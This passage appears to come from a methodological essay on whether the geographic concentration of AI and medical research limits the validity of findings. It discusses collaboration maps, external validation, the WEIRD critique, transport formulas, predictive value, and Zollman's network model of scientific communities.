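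The six groups do not match American regions. One includes institutions in New York, San Francisco, Chicago and Boston. Another has the University of Minnesota, Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore and Wake Forest University in North Carolina at its centre. Two are little more than pairs, Cincinnati with Yale and Berkeley with Chicago. A country-level map would not show this fragmentation, because all 79 universities would appear as a single point.

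Nananukul and Kejriwal linked two universities in the NIH network if they appeared in the same cluster of projects, because the NIH records do not show how partner universities divide a grant. Unlike in a co-authorship network, some linked universities may have worked on similar projects without working together. The paper is inconsistent about which projects the network covers, since the methods section mentions all NIH projects and a figure caption mentions only those on AI. The groups in the network are therefore only suggestive, but they show that geography is not needed to produce clusters.

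### Thresholds, first authors and databases

Analysts often leave small institutions off the map to make it readable. Tan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping artificial intelligence in problem-based and case-based medical education*, analysed 735 papers but mapped only institutions with at least four of them. Just 27 institutions remained, in six clusters. Maps in other fields are similarly selective:

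- In *The intersection of artificial intelligence and lung nodule research*, 204 of 2,408 institutions appear in the clusters.
- In *Global research trends in the application of artificial intelligence in oncology care*, 30 of 358 do.

Requiring a minimum number of papers excludes newcomers and institutions in countries with little research, which a study of regional concentration most needs to include. It can also make a field look more connected. In the NIH network, keeping only the 48 universities in the largest part raises the density from 0.062 to 0.14.

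Country maps can also leave out papers. Tan and colleagues mapped the 33 countries with at least three papers. The ten most productive countries have 266 papers in total, and the other 23 can have at most ten each. The map therefore covers at most 496 of the 735 papers and leaves out at least 239, almost a third. Some of the missing papers may come from countries with one or two papers, but most probably have no usable country in the data.

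The first-author rule has a similar effect. Of the 260 affiliations in the shoulder and elbow study, only 93 appear as a first author's institution. The study calculates density and modularity from all 260, but its finding that 48% of the research is American comes from those 93.

The choice of database can change a map even more. In the tongue-diagnosis study, the Web of Science network was about twice as dense as the CNKI network. China contributed to 252 of the 295 Web of Science papers, so the difference is not simply between international and Chinese research. The two sets had no papers in common, so an analyst using only Web of Science would have missed all 187 CNKI papers.

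Part of the gap in density may arise because Li, Yang and colleagues did not systematically merge institution names. Six of the ten most productive institutions in CNKI are Shanghai University of Traditional Chinese Medicine itself or one of its schools, centres or hospitals, whereas Web of Science lists the university once in its top ten. Merging names could close the gap only if it removed about 60 of the 189 institutions without removing any links, so unmerged names probably explain only part of the difference.

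The wording of a search also affects which papers are included. When Li, Yang and colleagues required Web of Science papers to mention traditional Chinese medicine, they lost 74 of the 295 relevant papers. Software settings can also remove links. On their map of CNKI keywords, an option that deletes redundant links reduced the number of links from 636 to 357 but kept all 220 keywords.

### Joint papers and joint data

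Velasquez Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that some collaborations in their network are nominal. Authors may list different institutions even when all the data and resources come from one practice. A surgeon who moves from a residency to a fellowship and then to a permanent post can also create links between hospitals that never worked together. They add that company-led collaborations may differ from those between universities, and that many of the 119 papers are reviews or descriptive articles without original data.

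Their own paper links institutions without any shared patient data, since all its data came from one Scopus search. It lists the Mayo Clinic, the University of Milan, and both the clinic and the medical school of the Universidad de los Andes in Santiago. On a collaboration map, it would add six links across three countries, including one between the university's clinic and its medical school.

Many authors use collaboration maps to judge how widely AI tools will work. In *Bibliometric Analysis of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Radiology and Medical Imaging*, Garba, Suleiman and colleagues (2026) found that eight of the ten most productive affiliations in their field are in North America. They warn that the field may produce tools suited to wealthy health systems rather than to children worldwide. Their concern is reasonable, but they did not test any tools or check which children's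 scans the developers used. Li, Yang and colleagues are more cautious, stating that publication patterns do not establish medical validity or diagnostic accuracy.

More links on the map can even accompany weaker evidence that a finding holds elsewhere. Suppose a hospital in Ohio trains a model on its own scans, and a team in Seoul later tests it on Korean patients and publishes the results alone. This is external validation, a test on data from a site that did not supply the training data. It is direct evidence about whether the model works elsewhere, but it adds no link to the map. If ten hospitals in one city pool their scans to train and test a model, their paper adds 45 links but provides no evidence about patients in any other city.

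To find out whether a result holds elsewhere, a reviewer has to record where each study's patients came from and whether anyone repeated the test on patients from another place, because author affiliations don't show either.

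## The argument that regional concentration limits findings

Many reviews of clinical AI infer directly from where the research took place that its findings may not hold elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* covers 37 studies, more of them from China than from any other country, with the United States second. It concludes that this concentration raises concerns about external validity, because other intensive care units may have different data, equipment and care. *Artificial intelligence for prediction of clinical response and therapeutic value*, a review of AI in pain treatment, makes the same inference.

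A list of countries can't support that conclusion alone. The full argument has four premises:

1. A few regions produce most of the research.
2. Researchers take their data, participants, expert labels and questions from near at hand.
3. Results depend on features that vary between regions, such as how common a disease is.
4. Papers state general conclusions without testing them elsewhere.

If all four premises are true, many published results apply to fewer people than readers would assume. Few would dispute the first, given how much AI research comes from China and the United States. The other three need more support.

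### How a result can depend on place

*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, mostly from a few regions and particularly from China. Gangrenous cholecystitis is a severe inflammation of the gallbladder in which part of its wall dies, and three of the studies tested AI models that predict it directly. The review lists several reasons why such models may not work elsewhere, including differences in disease prevalence, referral patterns, scanner settings and laboratory reference ranges. It does not measure the effects of these differences, but each has a plausible mechanism.

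Disease prevalence affects how far doctors can trust a warning. Estimates of how many patients with acute gallbladder inflammation have gangrene range from 2% to 30%. In one validation group, a model that reads CT scans detected 77% of the gangrenous cases and correctly cleared 83% of the other patients. Suppose it performs equally well in two hospitals that each see 1,000 patients:

| | 30% have gangrene | 2% have gangrene |
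|---|---|---|
| Patients with gangrene | 300 | 20 |
| Cases detected | 231 | 15 |
| False alarms | 119 | 167 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 66% | 8% |

The same model's warnings are correct two-thirds of the time in one hospital and about one time in twelve in the other. A hospital that knows how common the condition is among its patients can calculate this share in advance.

Referral patterns are harder to correct for. Another model relies partly on low blood potassium or sodium. At one hospital, 87.7% of patients with gangrene had low levels, compared with 48.1% of the other patients there. Wang and colleagues note that this gap may reflect when the blood was tested. If patients at that hospital usually arrived after days of illness, their levels would have had time to fall. The model could then miss cases in a health system where patients arrive sooner, and knowing the prevalence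 would not fix the problem.

Scanner settings can change how the same organ looks. Contrast dye brightens living tissue on a CT scan, so a part of the gallbladder wall that stays dark may be dead. But brightness also depends on the dose of dye and how soon the scan follows the injection. If a hospital scans earlier than the one that supplied the training images, a healthy wall may also look dark and cause a false alarm.

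A laboratory's reference range, the values it treats as normal, depends on the tests and units it uses. One study in the review links gangrene to a level of D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, above 1.18 micrograms per millilitre. Some laboratories report D-dimer in units that give about half the number for the same sample, so a result of 1.6 in one hospital would be about 0.8 in another, which is below the threshold.

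These differences do not necessarily follow national borders, since two hospitals in the same city can have different scanners and two on different continents can have the same type.

### The WEIRD critique

The best-known version of the argument concerns psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) cited an analysis of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population, and 99% of first authors were at Western universities. They called the populations in these studies WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

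They then compared WEIRD participants with others on tasks where many researchers had assumed the results were universal. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Across 16 societies, American undergraduates were the most susceptible, while San foragers in the Kalahari were unaffected. WEIRD participants were also frequent outliers in research on subjects such as fairness, cooperation and moral reasoning.

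Henrich and colleagues expected many traits to be universal, but argued that narrow samples cannot show which ones. They considered it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample if there is evidence that the trait varies little between populations, or if the sample is near the middle of the human range. For a diagnostic model, successful tests in several other countries would be evidence of this kind.

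In their reply, *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) agreed that the samples were too narrow but questioned some of the differences between cultures. People from different societies may behave differently in an experiment, such as an economic game, because they interpret the situation differently, even if their underlying psychology is the same.

Researchers have since applied the critique to AI research. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides et al., 2023) examined 128 papers from FAccT, a leading conference on fairness in AI, and found that 84% used only Western participants.

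### The standpoint argument

Some philosophers hold that all knowledge reflects the standpoint of the people who make it. Donna Haraway argued in a 1988 essay on "situated knowledges" that everyone observes the world from a particular position, and that researchers who claim otherwise hide their own. Sandra Harding asked scientists to examine their social position as critically as they examine their subject, and to begin with questions that arise from the lives of marginalised people.

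Helen Longino reached a related conclusion, starting from the view that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. She argued that if everyone in a research community shares an assumption, nobody is likely to notice it, so science needs criticism from people who do not share it.

This argument applies even when the data are representative. Suppose developers train a model to identify patients who need early surgery, using the past decisions of one country's surgeons as the labels. If those surgeons operate early by custom, the model will learn the custom as if it were a medical fact. Adding more patients from the same country would not reveal the problem, but a surgeon from a country with a different custom might notice it.

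The argument is less useful for deciding whether a particular field is too concentrated, because it applies to all research, including research spread evenly around the world, and does not predict how large an error will be. Country of affiliation is also a crude measure of researchers' standpoint, because many trained in one country and work in another.

Some researchers respond by describing their position in their papers. Septiandri and colleagues state that they are men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy who work mainly as academic and industry researchers, and that they wrote the paper in the United Kingdom. Such a statement helps readers look for shared assumptions but does not correct those assumptions.

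### Three separate charges

Critics of concentration often combine three charges:

- The estimate is wrong even for the population studied.
- The estimate is right for that population but has a narrower reach than the paper claims.
- Researchers as a group study a skewed set of questions.

The gallbladder models show how an estimate can be wrong for the hospital's own patients. Doctors rarely recognise gangrene before surgery; in one group of 121 confirmed cases, they had diagnosed only nine. Developers therefore rely on the tissue that surgeons remove, so the data omit patients who had gangrene but recovered without surgery. Suppose 100 patients have gangrene and 80 have surgery. If a model detects 64 of those 80, its measured detection rate is 80%. If it would detect only 6 of the other 20, whose disease is milder, the true rate is 70%. This error could arise in any country, and co-authors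 from abroad would not remove it unless they changed the method.

An estimate can be correct for the patients studied and still not apply widely. The model that uses potassium and sodium was trained on 897 patients at one hospital, tested on 109 later patients at the same hospital, and then released as an online tool. The test results may be accurate for that hospital, but the tool is available to doctors whose patients, referral patterns and laboratories may be quite different.

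Such gaps in testing are common. *From assistant to collaborator* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for kidney failure, found that only 22 of the 83 studies of models that learn from data included external validation. That count may overstate testing at other sites, because the review's definition of external validation included data from the same site at a later time. The lack of external validation in the other 61 studies is not evidence that their models are less accurate elsewhere.

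Researchers could also answer this objection by limiting their conclusions to the population they sampled. Henrich and colleagues point out that a narrow sample is less of a problem in that case.

### Location and the choice of questions

Regional concentration could also skew the choice of research questions, even if every individual finding is correct. Draux argues in *Fragmentation of AI research*, a blog post for Digital Science, that the concentration of AI research in high-income countries favours their problems over needs such as clean water, food and the treatment of diseases common in poorer regions.

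The best evidence comes from medical research as a whole. Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, linked almost 3.8 million articles to 111 conditions and measured each condition's burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For every 10 million DALYs a country lost to a condition, its researchers published about 74% more articles on it, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (17% to 131%). Worldwide, however, a condition's total burden did not predict how many articles it received.

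Both results can be true because rich countries publish far more. Suppose two countries have the same total burden of disease. In country A, cancer causes 80% of the burden and malaria 20%, while in country B the shares are reversed. Researchers in each country divide their papers according to local need, but those in A write 90 papers and those in B write 10. Together they publish 74 papers on cancer and 26 on malaria, although the two diseases cause equal harm overall.

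Research in poorer countries fits this pattern. According to *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, the groups of diseases that cause more than 70% of the burden in low-income countries account for almost 70% of those countries' publications. High-income countries publish so much more that this work has little effect on the world total.

The imbalance has lasted. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, linked 8.6 million articles to two decades of disease data. Diseases that mainly affect North America, Europe and Oceania tended to receive more research than their burden would justify. The gap between research and burden halved from 1999 to 2019, but it fell just as much when the team recalculated it with research shares fixed at their 1999 values. The improvement came from changes in disease, mainly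 a decline in infectious diseases, not from changes in research.

Researchers can change direction quickly, however. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of research on respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3% in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020 and 2021. The pandemic was unusual because it also struck the countries that produce most of the research.

These studies cover all medical research, but AI research shows signs of a similar imbalance. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 40% of the global burden of inherited anaemias that destroy red blood cells, such as sickle-cell disease. Only 13 of the 85 studies in *AI‐Augmented Hematological Signatures for Equitable Detection of Hereditary Hemolytic Anemia Carriers* came from the region.

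Location also affects research on AI methods. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They counted a country as specialising in a topic if the topic made up a larger share of the country's papers than of the world's. China specialised in computer vision and Japan in robotics, while the United States covered a wider range. A country was more likely to develop a new speciality if researchers who worked on that topic also tended to work on the country's existing specialities.

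Specialisation does not necessarily leave subjects neglected, since one country's strengths can fill another's gaps and countries also study some of the same topics. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) shows that language model researchers in the United States, China and the United Kingdom all pay substantial attention to reasoning, false outputs and efficient adaptation, alongside some national specialities.

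Researchers are more likely to neglect a subject when few of them have a local reason to study it, as with many of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (Belay, Hussen et al., 2025) found that research on language technology for African languages grew sharply after 2019, as grassroots groups formed to work on them. New models that need less training data appeared at around the same time and may explain part of the growth.

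### What concentration cannot show alone

Regional concentration alone does not show that estimates are wrong, claims are too broad, or research questions are skewed. Even if every study of an AI tool came from one country, a good sample of that country's patients would give correct estimates for them. The researchers' claims would not be too broad if they were limited to that country or if the tool worked equally well everywhere. Their questions would not be skewed if they chose which diseases to study by worldwide burden.

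Findings can also be limited when research is spread across many regions. If researchers in forty countries all used the same American dataset, a collaboration map would show a diverse field, but the results would all depend on one population.

The evidence on medical research supports the premise that researchers choose questions close to home. The rest of the argument depends on other tests:

| Premise | How to test it |
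|---|---|
| Researchers use data, participants and labels from near at hand | Compare the authors' countries with those of the people in their data |
| Results depend on features that vary between regions | Run the same clinical model on patients in another country, or repeat the same study of AI users in several regions |
| Papers generalise without testing elsewhere | Compare the conclusions with the samples and count the external validations |

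## The argument that validity depends on what is studied, not on who studies it

According to this argument, a study can mislead because of its participants, measurements or methods, but once a reader knows these, the researchers' country gives no further information about whether its findings are valid. For example, a team in Boston and a team in Beijing that analyse the same scans with the same code will get the same result. A critic who thinks a finding is limited therefore has to name the feature of the study that limits it.

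### Results that need no population

Some results in AI research are not about people or places. A theorem follows from its assumptions, and anyone can check the proof by hand or with proof-checking software. The same is true of the number of steps an algorithm needs. Merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order, never needs more than 19 million comparisons to sort a million items, and that would be true even if every paper on sorting came from one university.

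The population studied matters when a claim goes beyond a proof or a fixed test. Many theorems about machine learning assume that future data will resemble the training data. Such a theorem is true everywhere, but a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data can't rely on its conclusion. Similarly, anyone can check that a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in a fixed test, but its accuracy on patients' questions depends on which patients are asking.

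Regional concentration is a weaker objection to technical research than to applied AI. For example, the large Chinese and American shares of NeurIPS authors are little evidence of whether the papers' findings are valid.

### Studies not meant to generalise

Other studies involve people but make no claim about a wider population. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook defended such work against the complaint that its samples are biased and its settings artificial. Mook argued that critics often attack a generalisation the researchers never intended. An experiment may test a theory's prediction about what ought to happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen, even if it rarely does.

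Suppose 60 students at one university use a chatbot that sometimes gives wrong answers, and 20 of them abandon a correct answer to agree with it. The experiment shows that a chatbot can talk people out of a correct answer, even if all the students came from the same town. It does not show that a third of users elsewhere would do the same.

Mook added that artificial conditions can strengthen a generalisation. If the researchers had warned the students that the chatbot was often wrong and paid them for correct answers, the same result would be more worrying, since most users get neither.

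This defence covers only modest claims. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool needs to know how often it fails, not just that it can. The defence also doesn't cover claims that something is universal, because one population can refute them. *Generalizability is not optional* describes a study of social discounting, the tendency to sacrifice more for people one is close to. Researchers had already found this tendency in many countries. The study found it again among participants in the United States, but not in poor communities with low literacy in Bangladesh and Indonesia.

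The same team obtained both results, so differences between research groups cannot explain why the results differ. The team had to adapt the procedure for people with low literacy, but its checks suggested that problems with the method could not fully account for the difference.

### The transport formula

Many applied studies do aim at a wider population, and a result from one place can sometimes be recalculated for another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the conditions. They imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. Researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average, without running a second trial. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the formula is:

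P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

In this formula, x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The term do(x) means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of observing who chose it. P refers to Los Angeles and P* to New York. The formula averages the Los Angeles results across age groups, weighting them by New York's age distribution, which a census can supply. Age is an effect modifier, meaning that it changes the size of the treatment's effect.

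Suppose an AI tool raises novices' scores on a task by 10 points and experts' scores by 2. One site has 80% novices and another has 25%. The table shows the formula's result for each site with and without the tool, and the difference between the two.

| | Average score without the tool | Average score with the tool | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Experts | 70 | 72 | 2 |
| Site with 80% novices | 54 | 62.4 | 8.4 |
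| Site with 25% novices | 65 | 69 | 4.0 |

If the first site were in India and the second in Germany, each type of user would gain the same amount in both countries, but a reviewer might conclude that the tool works better in India. The Indian team could have predicted the German result from its own results for novices and experts and the share of German staff who were novices.

The formula can also be used to detect other differences between the sites. If the second site measured a gain of 7 points instead of the predicted 4, and the gap was too large to be chance, the mix of novices and experts could not fully explain the result. The tasks might differ, for example, or the tool might work better in one language.

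### Assumptions behind a transfer

The calculation depends on novices gaining the same amount at both sites, and likewise for experts. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers often list threats to external validity but seldom state the assumptions that would let a result transfer to another setting. Listing threats lets researchers look prudent while avoiding the criticism that an explicit assumption invites. Reviews of clinical AI omit such assumptions when they warn about regional concentration without specifying which feature of patients or hospitals would change the result.

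Pearl and Bareinboim make the assumptions explicit with a selection diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and a marker points to every variable whose mechanism may differ between two places. In the trial example, a marker points to age but none points to the outcome, because people of the same age respond alike. If every variable had a marker, researchers could not rely on any similarity between the two cities and would have to learn the effect in New York from scratch. Given a diagram, they can use algebraic rules to determine, before anyone collects data, whether a transfer is possible.

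Researchers need a diagram because they cannot tell from the data alone which formula to use. Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded language skills instead of age, and language skills do not affect the outcome but vary with age, which does. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, the effect is the same in both cities and adjusting would introduce an error. Both explanations can fit the recorded data equally well.

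The same problem could arise with the AI tool if researchers recorded job titles instead of experience. Suppose that at the first site all junior staff are novices and all senior staff are experts. At the second site half the staff are junior, but because promotion is slow, half of these juniors are already experts. Weighting by job title predicts a gain of 6 points at the second site (50% × 10 + 50% × 2). The true gain is 4 points, because only 25% of the staff are novices.

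The formula also fails if the treatment changes z. For example, trust in the tool may grow as people use it. Researchers would then need to know how much staff at the second site would trust the tool after receiving it, which they cannot learn from a staff list.

### One test in two clinics

As the gallbladder model showed, a test's warnings are less often correct where the disease is rarer. A formula gives the size of this effect for any test. It uses the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are correct:

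PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%, in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. In a clinic where 2% have it, the PPV is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 16%. The test is right for 90% of patients in both clinics, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not show the difference.

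Prevalence is the only input to the formula that changes, and the researchers' institution is not an input. But the calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and differences in referral patterns can change both. Only tests on patients from other places can show how often that assumption fails.

### Comparing populations

*A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* (Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath, 2022) applies causal diagrams to cross-cultural research. In this approach, researchers first define the quantity they want to estimate and the population it concerns. They then diagram how the populations may differ and use the diagram to work out the necessary adjustments.

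The definition of what is studied should be precise. For example, *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* suggests replacing "intelligence" with the expected score on one particular test, averaged over all schoolchildren in rural Thailand and Laos.

*Bridging theory and data* (Deffner, Fedorova and colleagues, 2024), a later paper co-written by two of the three researchers, works through an example of how conformity, the tendency to copy the majority, affects a society's cultural diversity. The effect may depend on how much people migrate, and young people may migrate more. Two societies could therefore show different effects only because one has a younger population, so researchers need to account for age before comparing them.

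If researchers recalculate the AI tool's gains of 8.4 and 4.0 points for a workforce with equal numbers of novices and experts, the gain is 6 points at each site, and the apparent difference between the countries disappears.

Such comparisons also require measures that work the same way everywhere. If people in one country hesitate to criticise a product in a survey, they may report more trust in an AI tool than people elsewhere who trust it just as much. Adjusting for age or experience would not remove this difference.

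For similar reasons, a sample from more countries is not always better. *Methods in Causal Inference Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) notes that testing some vaccines in one population may be as good as testing them in all populations, and that unnecessary sites waste money that could fund other research. Pooling data from several countries can even create errors. For example, researchers might study whether attending religious services makes people more generous. If people under-report their giving in some cultures and over-report it in others, the pooled data may show a link that does not exist.

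Bulbulia generally advises reporting each culture separately unless the measures are sound in all of them. Bulbulia still favours wider samples where cost and the research question allow, because nobody can tell how much people vary without studying them.

### Country in a review of cancer classifiers

*Support Vector Machine Models for Cancer Detection and Related Clinical Applications* (Mohamadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of support vector machines, a type of model that learns a boundary between groups such as patients with and without cancer. The review records the country of each first author's institution separately from the origin of the patients, samples and datasets, and treats only the origin of the data as relevant to transportability.

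The first author's institution was in China in 42 papers, but only 35 studies had patients, samples or datasets linked to China. Mohamadi and colleagues write that "neither pattern establishes bias on its own". They did not treat country as a cause of differences between studies or compare the models' performance by country.

The weaknesses they found were mostly in the methods. They rated 72 of the 75 studies at high risk of bias and the other three at unclear risk. The most common reasons for a high rating were small samples, poorly separated training and testing, and a lack of independent validation. Only 12 studies included any external validation. Since 33 papers had first authors outside China, at least 30 of those were also at high risk. Trusting papers from other countries more would therefore have helped readers little.

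Mohamadi and colleagues did not compare countries, partly because few studies reported the details needed for a fair comparison. The lack of a comparison is not evidence that the models work equally well everywhere. The researchers consider it uncertain whether a model will work in other settings if nobody has tested it across different ancestries, health systems and laboratory equipment.

Researchers can study culture as a cause, but they need a suitable design. *Identifying culture as cause* (Lonati, Lalive and Efferson, 2024) reviews methods that approximate randomly assigning people to a culture, such as comparing people who live just on either side of a cultural boundary. Sorting published results by the authors' country does not come close to such an experiment, because the studies also differ in patients, equipment and methods.

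### Unknown and unmeasured modifiers

The main practical objection to the transport formula is that researchers must know which features modify an effect and must have measured them. Bulbulia concedes that the function linking a result in a restricted sample to the target population is usually unknown.

Poststratification reweights a sample to match a population. According to *A causal inference framework for poststratification*, it requires that, among people who are alike on the weighting variables, taking part in the study is unrelated to the outcome. Researchers cannot confirm this from the data. The sample does not have to resemble the population in every measured respect.

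Researchers may also have recorded the wrong variables. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) uses two large replication projects, with 680 studies at 65 sites, to examine how well effects generalise between sites. Its background variables include political ideology, gender, age, education and income. If a study of an AI tool recorded only variables like these, nobody could reweight its results by experience with the task, which is what matters in the novice example.

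If a finding fails in a new country, its defenders can always blame an unmeasured modifier, some feature of the new participants. *Generalizability Crisis Meets Heterogeneity Revolution* calls this the hidden moderator problem, and argues that it is logically impossible to be certain whether the finding was false or merely limited to the original population. The best protection is to name the modifier in advance and predict how much it should change the result.

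But people who think concentration limits validity face the same difficulty. To argue that a finding from China will fail in Kenya, they must assume that some factor affecting the result differs between the two countries, and adding authors from more countries would not identify that factor.

When nobody knows the modifiers, researchers can study the target population directly. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that a claim need not hold in an experimental setting before anyone can establish it for the place of interest. A hospital can therefore test a tool on its own patients without deciding whether a foreign study applies to them.

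Researchers can also state the limits of their findings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends specifying, for each trial, the population, task, organisational setting and AI system the results are meant to cover. The guidelines mention the difference between novices and experts and warn that AI systems change quickly. A result may therefore not apply to a newer model even if the users and their country stay the same.

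### Missing groups

Reweighting cannot supply information about people the researchers never studied. Suppose the first site had only novices, who gained 10 points. The second site still has 25% novices, so its expected gain is 2.5 points plus 75% of the average expert gain. If experts could gain anything from 0 to 10 points, the second site's expected gain could be anywhere from 2.5 to 10 points.

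A small group causes a milder version of this problem. If 20% of the staff at the first site are experts and the estimate of their gain is wrong by 4 points, the site's average is wrong by only 0.8 points. But the prediction for the second site, where 75% are experts, is wrong by 3 points.

For sparse samples, Kennedy and Gelman propose fitting a statistical model in which the treatment effect varies with people's background, then averaging over the target population. This can make better use of small groups, but if a group is missing altogether, the estimate for it depends entirely on the model's assumptions.

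Whether a study misses a group depends on whom it recruits, so a team in California can fix the problem by recruiting experts in Nairobi. Being based in Nairobi doesn't fix it if the team recruits only its own students. But if researchers mostly recruit nearby, a field concentrated in a few regions will probably keep missing the same groups.

### Local knowledge

The hardest objection to answer is that local researchers may be the ones who know which modifiers matter. This is a practical version of the standpoint argument. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly put a mark on children's faces and then showed them a mirror. A child who removes the mark is assumed to recognise the reflection.

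In Kenya, most of the children froze instead, which could have counted as a failure. Local adults explained that the children, who knew the experimenter had put the mark there, did not want to disobey an authority figure.

Another example from the same paper is a test of whether children can wait for a larger reward. Japanese children waited longer than American children when the reward was a marshmallow, but not as long when it was a wrapped gift. Waiting to eat is a stronger custom in Japan, and waiting to open presents is stronger in the United States. A researcher who knew only one of the two countries could easily have mistaken a custom for a difference in self-control.

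These cases show that local knowledge can correct an interpretation, but that knowledge does not have to come from an author. In Kenya it came from adults in the community, whose contribution would not appear on a collaboration map unless they were listed as authors. A local affiliation does not guarantee local knowledge, since an academic in a capital city may know little about a distant village.

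Even so, people who know a place well often live there. If nearly all the researchers in a field work in a few regions and do not consult people elsewhere, they will probably overlook some conditions that change the results. Their location would then help to predict errors, even though it would not cause them directly.

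## The argument that separate research communities make findings more reliable

Some philosophers of science think that more collaboration, which critics of regional concentration usually recommend, can make findings less reliable, because a closely connected community may settle on a wrong answer before anyone has tested the alternatives properly. Communities that work apart are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

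Suppose each of two teams has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that an AI tool helps doctors. If their errors are unrelated, both teams will be wrong 1% of the time. If every error comes from a shared, flawed dataset, both will be wrong 10% of the time, and the second study adds no evidence.

### Zollman's model

The best-known version of the argument is a computer simulation from 2007. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The simulation has four steps:

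1. Each scientist starts with a random belief, from 0 to 1, about how likely the new method is to be better.
2. Scientists whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method, and the rest use the old one.
3. Everyone sees their own results and those of the scientists they have links to, and updates their belief using Bayes' rule.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until everyone uses the old method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

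Scientists learn nothing about a new method by using the old one. If the new method is better but everyone goes back to the old one, the community gets no further evidence and loses the better method for good. Adopting a worse new method is a mistake that corrects itself, because scientists keep collecting results from it.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers. The new treatment is better, but the two who try it, C and D, both get slightly discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

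| Researcher | Initial belief | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the researchers share their results, all four beliefs fall below 0.5 and nobody tries the treatment again. If they don't share them, D continues and may discover the error. Two misleading results in a row occur 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

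Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each network 10,000 times. In a cycle, each scientist is linked only to two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle in which one scientist is also linked to everyone else, and in a complete network all the scientists are linked to each other. Scientists in the cycle found the better method most often, and those in the complete network found it least often but were much faster.

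Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the six-scientist networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and sparser networks were more successful. Unlucky results influenced more scientists in dense networks. When the new method did worse than expected, about four times as many scientists changed methods in the complete six-person network as in the most reliable one.

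These results do not support complete separation. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had just enough links to keep everyone connected, so a group that found the right answer could still pass it on. Zollman recommends limiting information only if the network stays connected.

### A narrow range of conditions

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's model with many other settings (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). Zollman had given the two methods almost equal success rates, 50% and 50.1%, and each scientist tried one of them 1,000 times per round. With a difference that small, even 1,000 trials give little indication of which method is better.

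The table shows what happens with ten scientists as the new method improves. The middle column gives the chance that 1,000 trials of the better method make it look worse, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Success rate of the new method | Chance that 1,000 trials mislead | Advantage of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | Largest |
| 51% | 25% | Under 2 percentage points |
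| 52.5% | 5% | None |

The advantage also shrinks when there are more scientists or they collect more data per round. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle found the better method in 100% of runs and the complete network in 99.12%. The cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

Sparse networks help only when the methods are hard to tell apart, the community is small and each batch of data is small. For those cases, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies that keep every result available to everyone, such as requiring more data before anyone draws a conclusion or encouraging some scientists to keep testing an unpopular method.

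In a preprint of their paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is milder, partly because two experiments with people found some evidence that fewer connections can help. Angere and Olsson (2016) also describe studies in social psychology and economics in which dense communication harmed a group's performance. But more connected networks do better in some other models, including one in which biased scientists try to sway their colleagues. In an overview, Zollman (2025) concludes that the structure of a network has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

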